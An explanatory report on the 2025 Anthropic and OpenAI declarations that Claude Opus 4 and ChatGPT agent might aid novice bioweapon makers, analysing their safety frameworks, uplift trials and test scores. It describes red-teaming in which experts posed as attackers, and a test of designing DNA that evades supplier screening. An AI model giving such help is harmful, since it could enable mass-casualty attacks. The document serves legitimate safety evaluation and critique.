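# The 2025 declarations by Anthropic and OpenAI that their AI models might help novices make biological weapons

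## What did Anthropic and OpenAI declare in 2025?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can explain laboratory methods and help plan experiments. These abilities are useful to biologists, but they could also help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each released a model with a public warning that it might help people without specialist training make such weapons. Both companies tightened their safeguards, although they said they did not know whether their models had become that capable.

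Anthropic issued its warning on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The model's *System Card* (2025), a report on its safety tests and results, states that Anthropic had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed the capabilities threshold" for stricter safeguards, but could not "clearly rule out" the risks. Anthropic therefore released the model under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a "precautionary, provisional action". It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day under the older ASL-2 protections. Anthropic said in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

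OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks on its own virtual computer. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain". It described this as "a precautionary approach", since it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating "severe biological harm". OpenAI used nearly the same wording in its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), but described itself there as "exercising caution".

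In this report, a declaration is a developer's public statement that it is treating a released model as possibly past a biological risk threshold. The dates of the declarations are public, but neither company gave an onset date, meaning the date from which AI models in fact gave would-be attackers significant help.

### The companies' safety frameworks

Both companies were applying voluntary rules that they had written themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what protections it will add if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability, set in advance, at which the framework requires stronger protections. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, TIME magazine's story on the launch of Claude Opus 4, Perrigo pointed out that Anthropic judged its own compliance and that a breach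 carried no outside penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation.

Anthropic first published its framework in September 2023. The version that applied to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch (Anthropic replaced it with a new version in February 2026). The policy uses names such as CBRN-3 for its thresholds, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and names such as ASL-3 for its safeguards. Calling Claude Opus 4 an "ASL-3 model" therefore describes the protections around it, not what it can do. Those protections covered misuse by customers and theft of the model by criminals or terrorists. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided to apply the ASL-3 safeguards.

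OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It has two levels of ability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The framework focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI promised not to release a High model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of such harm, and to have safeguards for a Critical model in place while still developing it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

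### The two thresholds compared

Each threshold concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. A model that repeats an alarming fact from a common textbook provides no uplift. Each threshold also concerns novices, who know some science but lack the specialised biological training that the task would normally need. Anthropic's example is a person with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

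| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High (biology and chemistry) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| With what weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Known biological or chemical threats |
| How much help | "Significantly" helps them obtain, make or deploy a weapon | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create the threat |
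| Compared with what | Online resources of 2023 | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Time and money assumed | Funding and up to one year | None given in the definition |
| Next level up | CBRN-4 | Critical |

A model past one company's threshold would probably be near the other's, but the two thresholds use different baselines, which matters for dating a risk. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Anthropic uses 2023, when chatbots were already in wide use, and its policy doesn't specify whether they count among that year's "online resources". Neither baseline moves forward with time, so a new model could be past the threshold even if a rival's product already gave novices the same help. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to know how much risk the current generation of models was creating relative to 2023, but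 acknowledged that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

The definitions are even vaguer about how much help counts, using the words "significantly" and "meaningful" without giving numbers. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and said it kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would worry it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the published definitions and test results whether a model has crossed the threshold.

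Small differences in wording also change the threshold. In the main table of Anthropic's policy, CBRN-3 means helping people to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons. The appendix uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so help with a single stage might be enough. OpenAI's framework refers to creating a known threat, whereas its July declaration refers to creating "severe biological harm". Read literally, the July phrase sets a higher threshold, because injuring thousands of people with a dangerous organism takes more than growing it.

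Both companies concentrated on biological weapons. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relied on government partners for all chemical, radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI also used its biological tests as the indicator of chemical weapons risk, reasoning that a biological attack could do more damage.

Both companies also defined a higher threshold, which neither said its model had reached. A model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by bringing a team with the skills of new biology PhDs close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed team. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, and it ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that can produce a regulated or new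 biological threat with no human involved when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent at High, the level below. It reported that experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, had tried to design new threats with the model and rated none of their attempts "Critical".

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Developers often test a model's abilities using a helpful-only version, which lacks the trained refusals. The ordinary version would decline many of the questions, and refusals reveal little about what a model knows. Anthropic divided its tests into two kinds. In a rule-out test, the company sets a score that a dangerous model should reach, so a model that scores lower is clearly below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and a model that passes it has demonstrated the dangerous ability. Rule-in tests usually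 involve trials with human participants, which are slow and difficult to run, and Anthropic relied mostly on rule-out tests. A high score on a rule-out test means only that the test has not ruled out the dangerous ability.

Under Anthropic's policy, that limited result required the company to act. To keep a model on ASL-2, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, the policy reads, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant applying stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4 got them because Anthropic could not make that case. Anthropic had expected this situation, warning in a footnote to the policy of "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company would still be unable to rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

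After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would get the stronger protections even if the company had not yet found them necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they were needed and wanted to start learning from their use. The new model's clearly better scores then gave it another reason to use them. But the event of 22 May 2025 was primarily a product launch, with safeguards Anthropic had already decided to use.

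The date of each declaration marks when the company stopped promising that its models could not help novices make biological weapons. It does not show when, or whether, a model became able to help. Similarly, suppose a bakery starts making almond cakes beside its bread and, from 1 June, prints "may contain nuts" on every loaf. The baker has found no nuts in the bread, but she can no longer promise that there are none. The first loaf with an almond in it might leave the shop in August, or there might never be one, or it might have left in April if her earlier checks were careless.

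OpenAI had no equivalent rule. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group weighs test results with everything else it knows, in what OpenAI called a "holistic judgment". The group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. "Treat as High, without definitive evidence" is not among the listed options, although the list is open-ended. OpenAI had also promised to begin work on safeguards for any system that seemed likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which OpenAI published on 18 June, said that the company expected upcoming models to reach High and that its current model, o3, was still below it. A month later, OpenAI described its recent models as having been "on the cusp" and ChatGPT agent as one more small step.

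Anthropic was formally following a rule while OpenAI was making a choice, but the difference was smaller in practice because Anthropic had also chosen to act early.

### How the press reported it

News of Anthropic's decision got out before the launch. TIME published its story and then temporarily took it down, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same day. Perrigo's story opens with the claim, attributed to Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan, that the newest AI models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons". In his quoted remarks, Kaplan said that somebody could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", but he also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

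Other coverage of Claude Opus 4 was milder. The trade site TechRepublic covered the 22 May announcement in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), a headline that could have described a routine security upgrade. The Decoder, a German-based AI news site, reported that it was still unclear whether the model strictly required ASL-3.

OpenAI's declaration produced stronger headlines. Fortune's headline for Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025) ends with "dangerous bioweapon development" and omits "might". Nolan wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which presents the definition of the threshold as a finding about the agent. The article mentions further down that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror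 risk* (2025) softens "raises" to "might raise" in its first sentence.

Headline writers were only partly responsible for this. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had posted on social media that "the risk is very real", and Nolan quoted him. But Barak had also written that OpenAI could not say for sure whether the model would enable a novice to create severe biological harm.

Only some of the July coverage was as careful as The Decoder's. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* begins by saying that OpenAI had "officially classified" the agent as "a high bio-risk tool". This conflates the model with the product. "High" was OpenAI's grade for what the model might be able to do, and the product that customers could use had safeguards meant to keep them from doing it. The newsletter Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* also has an alarming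 title, but it quotes the disclaimer in full. The most careful paraphrase came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. NTI's *Risky Business* says the classification means that OpenAI "believes there is a risk that Agent could meaningfully help novices" create agents capable of severe harm, and that the company was taking precautions.

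## Why could Anthropic not rule out the risk from Claude Opus 4?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic ran ten biological tests on both. Three of the tests concerned CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial help to a state weapons programme, and Anthropic concluded that both models were far below it. The others mostly concerned CBRN-3, the lower threshold for help to people with basic scientific training, and Claude Opus 4's results on these were mixed. People who used it wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, it scored highly on long virology tasks, and the biosecurity specialists who questioned it saw more risk than before. On two other tests it scored well below the level Anthropic had set as a sign of danger, and two more had become so easy that they could not rule out the risk.

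Anthropic tested versions of each model from several stages of training, including helpful-only versions. It gave its decision-makers a report with every version's scores, so that one version's weak result could not hide another's strong one. A second internal team reviewed and criticised the findings. The published results come from the released models unless Anthropic states otherwise, and the company withheld some thresholds and scores because it considered them sensitive.

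### The planning trial

Anthropic's most direct measure of uplift was an experiment in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. Those groups also had Claude's research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons for longer before answering. Participants could use any software they liked but received no hints on how to use it. They produced only written plans, which the consulting firm Deloitte graded with a detailed scoring guide covering the key steps.

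Such trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had run similar trials on older models.

| Group | Average score | Uplift (ratio to control) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only (control) | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
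| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each group's average score by the control group's. (The rounded scores in the table give slightly different ratios, 1.68 and 2.52.) It judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It based these thresholds on an unpublished analysis of possible threats. Anthropic acknowledged that a written exercise is a much weaker guide to a real attack, which also depends on practical laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence. It said it used a similar threshold anyway to be cautious.

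Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 on this test was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the bar of 2.8 to rule out CBRN-3. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to an average score of 70%, and the Claude Opus 4 group averaged seven points less.

Every participant's plan, including those written with Claude, contained what Anthropic called critical failures. Possibly none of the plans would have worked, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that 63% of them would have. Four months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) added that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than those of the control group, though a plan with fewer critical failures can still fail. The participants had at most two days, so the trial didn't test whether novices with more time could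 find and correct their mistakes.

### An upper bar that no model could reach

The bar for significant additional risk is an uplift of 5, which is impossible to reach if the control group scores 25%, because the group using the model would have to score 125%. Even a perfect score of 100% would be an uplift of only 4.

Ho and Berg (2025) raised this objection for the research group Epoch AI about three weeks after the launch, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They noted that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so a score above 100% was conceivable. They also doubted that Anthropic had left out the range to protect dangerous information, because knowing a test's maximum mark would not help an attacker. Anthropic informally answered the same objection by saying that it measured uplift in several ways and knew that this metric behaved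 a little strangely because it caps out, which suggests that the scores do have a ceiling.

Anthropic had also given an alternative form of the upper bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggested that it might mean the assisted group's gain divided by the assisted group's own score:

raw uplift = (assisted score − control score) ÷ assisted score

On this definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to an uplift of 5, because 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Claude Opus 4's raw uplift would be (63 − 25) ÷ 63, or about 0.60. Ho and Berg thought it would be more natural to subtract the control score from the assisted score, which gives 0.38. With a control score of 25%, a perfect assisted score gives 0.75 under either definition, so a raw uplift of 0.8 was also impossible to reach.

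The uplift ratio depends heavily on how well people do without AI. If the control group had scored 40%, the uplift would have been only 2.5 even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan, and that is acceptable under Anthropic's thresholds. If the control group had scored 5%, a score of 25% with Claude would count as significant additional risk, although those plans would be no better than the ones the real control group wrote using the internet.

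Once the control group had scored 25%, the ceiling meant that the trial could not produce a result in Anthropic's highest risk category. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but the lack of a positive finding was partly due to how the company had set up its measurements. The trial could still have produced a result above the lower bar of 2.8, which was the bar that mattered for ruling out the risk.

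### How precise was the ratio?

Anthropic did not define "±" in its account of the biological tests, and the meaning matters because the groups were so small.

One possibility is that the ±13% is the uncertainty in each group's average. The control average could be anywhere from 12% to 38%, and the Claude Opus 4 average anywhere from 50% to 76%. The uplift could then be as low as 50 ÷ 38, or 1.3, and as high as 76 ÷ 12, or 6.3. Both averages are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions, so these figures are outer limits. Still, they range from a small benefit to well above the threshold for significant additional risk.

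The "±" could instead give the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants' scores varied. A group's average varies less than individual scores do, and its uncertainty is usually measured by the standard error. With nine people in each group, a standard deviation of 13 points gives a standard error of 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. If each average moves by that amount in opposite directions, the uplift for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 2.0 to 3.3. This range is much narrower, but it still includes the 2.8 bar.

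Claude Opus 4 would have reached the bar if the control group's average had been slightly lower, at 22.5%, because 63% is 2.8 times that. In a control group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have lowered the average enough. Anthropic therefore had good reason not to rely on the gap between 2.53 and 2.8, whichever meaning of "±" it intended.

### Virology tasks and expert questioning

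The long virology tasks tested what Claude could do by itself. Anthropic developed them with Deloitte, Signature Science and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The model worked as an agent, carrying out a series of steps using software tools. Each of the two tasks concerned acquiring a different pathogen and required the model to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. To succeed, the model had to complete every subtask accurately.

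Anthropic decided that a score below 50% on these tasks would rule out the dangerous ability, a score above 80% would count as positive evidence for it, and anything in between would require further evaluation. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second. Anthropic wrote that the scores increased its concern, but it did not explain why the first score was not enough to show that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. One plausible reason is that the tasks covered only parts of the process of making a weapon. Another is that the second score was below 80%.

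Anthropic labelled the results "max of 5" and "pass@5", which normally means that the best of five attempts counts. This scoring can overstate how much the model would help a novice, who might not know which of five different answers was right. Anthropic made this point about its creative biology test, where it preferred the average score because an attacker could not check the answers. But counting the best attempt is the more cautious choice when the purpose is to rule out a danger.

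Most of Claude Opus 4's improvement over Claude Sonnet 3.7 on these tasks came from designing genetic sequences, with less from the laboratory protocols. On the first task, the ordinary versions scored higher than the helpful-only versions, which had their refusals removed. Removing refusals does not always produce a model's best performance, which is one reason to test several versions.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days red teaming the models, which meant questioning them while posing as people seeking help with a weapon. The specialists assessed in a written report, without a numerical threshold, whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found "substantially increased risk" from Claude Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Its answers on some topics were more accurate and complete than those of earlier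 models, but it remained poor at other important steps and still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

Several of Anthropic's outside testers also reported that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Their opinion deserves some weight because they knew earlier models and could follow up on weak answers, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. But Anthropic published only short summaries of their findings, so readers cannot judge which new abilities impressed the testers or how much those abilities would help a novice.

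### Tests that had become too easy

Anthropic could no longer use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory virology, to rule out danger. Claude Opus 4 scored above Anthropic's threshold of 22.1%, the average score of human experts, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Anthropic therefore called the test saturated, a word that usually means models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

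Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best published score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. With a bar of 22.1%, the test could not rule out the risk from any model as capable as Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could still be used to compare models, and it placed Claude Opus 4 only slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The status of LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of biological research skills from the research organisation FutureHouse, is less clear. Anthropic used four parts: interpreting figures, understanding protocols, working with DNA sequences, and planning molecular cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA). A model had to match or exceed human performance on all four to reach the bar. Claude Opus 4 did so on three but missed the bar because it was far below human level at interpreting figures.

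However, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) points out that Anthropic had already called LAB-Bench saturated when assessing Claude Sonnet 3.7, and had said that it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. Anthropic did not repeat that warning for the Claude 4 models. It also ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools, which real users could have, so the scores may understate what the models could do. The fact that Claude Opus 4 did not reach the bar is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

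### Tests on which Claude Opus 4 fell short

The clearest reassuring number came from 33 questions that Deloitte staff wrote about biological weapons. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic had collected answers from three groups for comparison: novices with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in a relevant field, and experts with relevant PhDs. Outside specialists graded the answers by hand. A model would meet the threshold if it matched or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, which meant at least 27 of the 33.

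Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.5 each beat them on 18. Anthropic considered the test unreliable because humans graded it, so a difference of one question means little.

Stein-Perlman called this bar "absurd", along with the bars in the planning trial. A model might give a novice significant help well before it outperformed experts on four out of five questions, and Claude Opus 4 already outperformed them on about half. Its score of 17 may therefore be weak evidence that a novice would learn nothing useful, even if it is well below the bar.

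In the other test, also from SecureBio, the model had to design genetic material that could be assembled into a dangerous virus and would also get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' orders. The test covered ten pathogens, and success on one would have been enough to reach the bar. Every model Anthropic tested could meet one of the two requirements, but none could meet both in the same design.

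This failure is more informative than the knowledge score, because a real attacker using this route would need both parts to work. But the test did not include a person who could correct the models' errors or combine their partial successes, so it shows only that the models could not complete the task by themselves. Anthropic had also defined a result that would count as close to the bar, but it did not state whether either Claude 4 model had achieved that result.

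### Ruling out the higher threshold

Anthropic was more confident that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. It based this judgment on three tests of whether the model could help experts develop new biological threats.

SecureBio supplied the first test, a set of questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. These are a rough substitute for questions about weapons, which would be dangerous to write down. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, against 0.41 ± 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 0.1, but nobody had yet measured how people do on the test.

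Anthropic had no clear bar for this test and treated a score similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that the new model was not much more dangerous. It also warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small improvements hides the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold, so it did not use the test as strong evidence against ASL-4.

Faculty.ai, an AI company, helped design six computational biology tasks that involved analysing pathogens with specialised software and large databases. On four of them, all the models scored clearly below the lower threshold, under which Anthropic could rule out danger. On the other two, many of the outputs exceeded it. Anthropic discounted some of the high scores because models could find the answers in published research or recall them from training, and the tasks were meant to test work on new pathogens. This correction is reasonable,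 but it means the tasks did not fully measure that ability.

Finally, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days asking several helpful-only versions to help think up and design weapons. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but thought Claude Opus 4 was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic considered far from the CBRN-4 threshold.

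Together, these tests support Anthropic's conclusion that the model was unlikely to help experts much. They show little about novices, who could benefit from an explanation of standard methods even if an expert would learn nothing from it.

### Why did Claude Sonnet 4 get the lower standard?

Anthropic ran the same tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and concluded that it could remain under ASL-2. The two models' results on the CBRN-3 tests and the DNA-screening test were as follows.

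| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% is positive evidence | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Deloitte's questioning | No fixed bar | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |
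| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Knowledge questions | Equal to or better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three | Approaching human level |
| DNA screening | Complete design for one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

Three of these tests clearly separated the models: the planning trial, the virology tasks and Deloitte's questioning. These were also the tests that had made Anthropic more worried about Claude Opus 4. In the planning trial, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose uplift was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated scoring guide. Deloitte's specialists also found the two Sonnet models similar, and both clearly behind Claude Opus 4.

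The case for Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker on the virology tasks. It scored 55% and 63.5%. Both scores were above 50%, so neither ruled out the dangerous ability, and Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic instead stressed that the model was below 80%, its bar for positive evidence of the ability, but a score below that bar does not rule the ability out. Anthropic also wrote in its report on activating ASL-3 that Claude Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with two scores between 50% and 80%.

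The planning trial supported the decision more strongly, though this again depends on what "±" means. If it is the standard deviation, the same calculation as before puts Claude Sonnet 4's uplift between 1.3 and 2.2, well below the 2.8 bar. If it is the uncertainty in the averages, the range is 0.8 to 4.4, and the trial rules out very little. The participants also used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

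Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic repeatedly described Claude Sonnet 4 as less capable than Claude Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous abilities. The comparison was not enough to keep Sonnet 4 on ASL-2, because a model had to be far enough below the threshold, and nobody had established how far below it Opus 4 was, if at all. Anthropic had also not explained which test results its decision depended on, or what most of its bars meant. Sonnet 4's similarity to Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a better argument, but only if Anthropic had been right to clear Sonnet 3.7.

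Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, so Claude Opus 4 would have received them even with somewhat lower scores. The different treatment of the two models therefore does not mean that the CBRN-3 threshold lies between them.

The contrast is still useful evidence that the models differed in ability, because the thresholds were the same and Deloitte graded both groups' plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 21 points higher on average than those with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was therefore responding to something specific about Claude Opus 4, not just to a general worry about AI and biology that would have applied to every new model.

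Ho and Berg concluded that the tests AI companies were using did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, because the same tests made such help plausible and could not rule it out. Anthropic said it had left the question open because determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it.

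## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent as High capability?

Claude Opus 4 scored clearly higher than its predecessors on several of Anthropic's tests, but ChatGPT agent did only about as well on most of OpenAI's biological tests as o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April 2025 and judged to be below the High threshold. OpenAI treated the agent as High anyway, because it thought its models had been close to the threshold for months and that even a small improvement might move one of them past it.

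### The forecast and the decision

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability, but gave no date. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level. He was worried about people replicating threats that experts already knew well, and said that AI was not yet creating completely unknown ones.

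In the June post, OpenAI also acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people make biological weapons and could not definitively predict misuse. Wet-lab studies, in which novices attempt harmless substitute tasks in a laboratory, would provide more direct evidence. OpenAI said it was investing in such studies but adding safeguards in the meantime, because it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs". None of the tests it published for ChatGPT agent a month later took place in a laboratory.

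OpenAI explained the decision on 17 July in only a few sentences of the system card. It said that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, a phrase it had used since February, and that the new model was slightly better. OpenAI acknowledged that each recent gain might look minor in isolation. It believed that "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold", but did not say that this step had done so.

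Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the threshold more loosely than the framework does. In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, she wrote that OpenAI classifies a model as High if "before any safety controls, it could significantly lower barriers to bio misuse", and that this applies "even if risk isn't certain". The framework's definition covers models that can give novices meaningful help, while Gu's wording would also include models that only might. That would make "High" and "possibly High" almost the same, which may be why some OpenAI staff wrote that they had "classified" the agent as High while the system card says only that the company was treating it as High.

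Gu's phrase "before any safety controls" also means that tests of the protected product cannot settle the classification.

### Four written tests

OpenAI's framework provides for "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI published none with the agent's biological results, so readers can compare the agent only with human experts and earlier models.

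| Test | Human scores | ChatGPT agent | Earlier OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | None published | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Average 40% | Above 40% | Agent no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below 42% | Agent highest, but all below 42% |
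| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Above 63%, not above 80% | Same range |

The long-form questions covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. It graded the answers with another of its models, o1-preview, after checking that model's grading against a biosecurity expert's. A score above 20% at every stage means that the model gave some accurate information at each one, but not that anyone could complete the process with its help. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell whether 20% is high. The test also did little to distinguish the agent from o3, and OpenAI had already warned in its April system card for o3 that the test was approaching saturation.

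The virology questions came from SecureBio, which also supplied some of Anthropic's tests. They combined text with images and tested whether a model could work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. The helpful-only version of the agent did no better than earlier models, even with web browsing. Every model on the chart beat the human average. That included GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had never treated as High, so beating the average evidently wasn't enough for that classification.

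ProtocolQA is a set of questions from FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench. Each question contains a published laboratory protocol with a serious error and describes the failed result. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options, which makes guessing much harder. It also gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other model OpenAI tested but lower than the median scientist.

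In April, OpenAI had reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing beat the median scientist on the same test, with a score that the agent's system card gives as 43%. OpenAI later lowered o3's score after doing more to remove contamination, which happens when a model finds a test's answers online instead of working them out. But in April OpenAI had the higher score and still judged o3 to be below High, while in July it treated the agent as High with a score below the median scientist's. This test therefore doesn't explain why the two decisions differed.

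Contamination is an awkward problem for a model whose main purpose is to search the web. An agent that can find the right method in an obscure scientific paper would be useful to an attacker, but if it finds a discussion of the test questions instead, its score is not evidence that it could help one. OpenAI's fourth test avoided this problem because the company and Gryphon Scientific had never published the questions.

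The last test covered tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people usually learn by doing. Its questions were meant to cover facts that a person would know only from working in the field or from having tried a particular protocol. The agent scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of the PhD experts, but did not beat the 80% that OpenAI calls the expert consensus (presumably the score for the experts' pooled answers). Compared with human performance, this was the most worrying of the four results, but o3 had already scored in the same range in April.

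### Where the agent improved on o3

The clearest improvements appeared when eight members of SecureBio's AI team examined a helpful-only version of the agent by hand. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on tasks that required finding and combining information from several sources. They thought this gave it some qualitatively new abilities that would be useful to an attacker.

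SecureBio chose its questions to test whether the agent could answer ones that o3 could not. From the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic had also used, it picked 15 questions that o3 answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and 10 easier ones as a control. The agent answered the easy questions and failed the hard ones, much as o3 did.

The agent scored lower than o3 on two unpublished tests, about human pathogens and molecular biology. SecureBio's likely explanation was that, during its testing, the agent apparently stopped running its usual long series of searches and began answering after a single burst of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds long. The scores therefore probably understate what the agent could do, and they would have been imprecise anyway because each test had only 10 questions.

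The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a very difficult test that SecureBio uses as a harmless substitute for questions about weapons. SecureBio chose ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Transformer highlighted this result as evidence that the agent was riskier than previous models.

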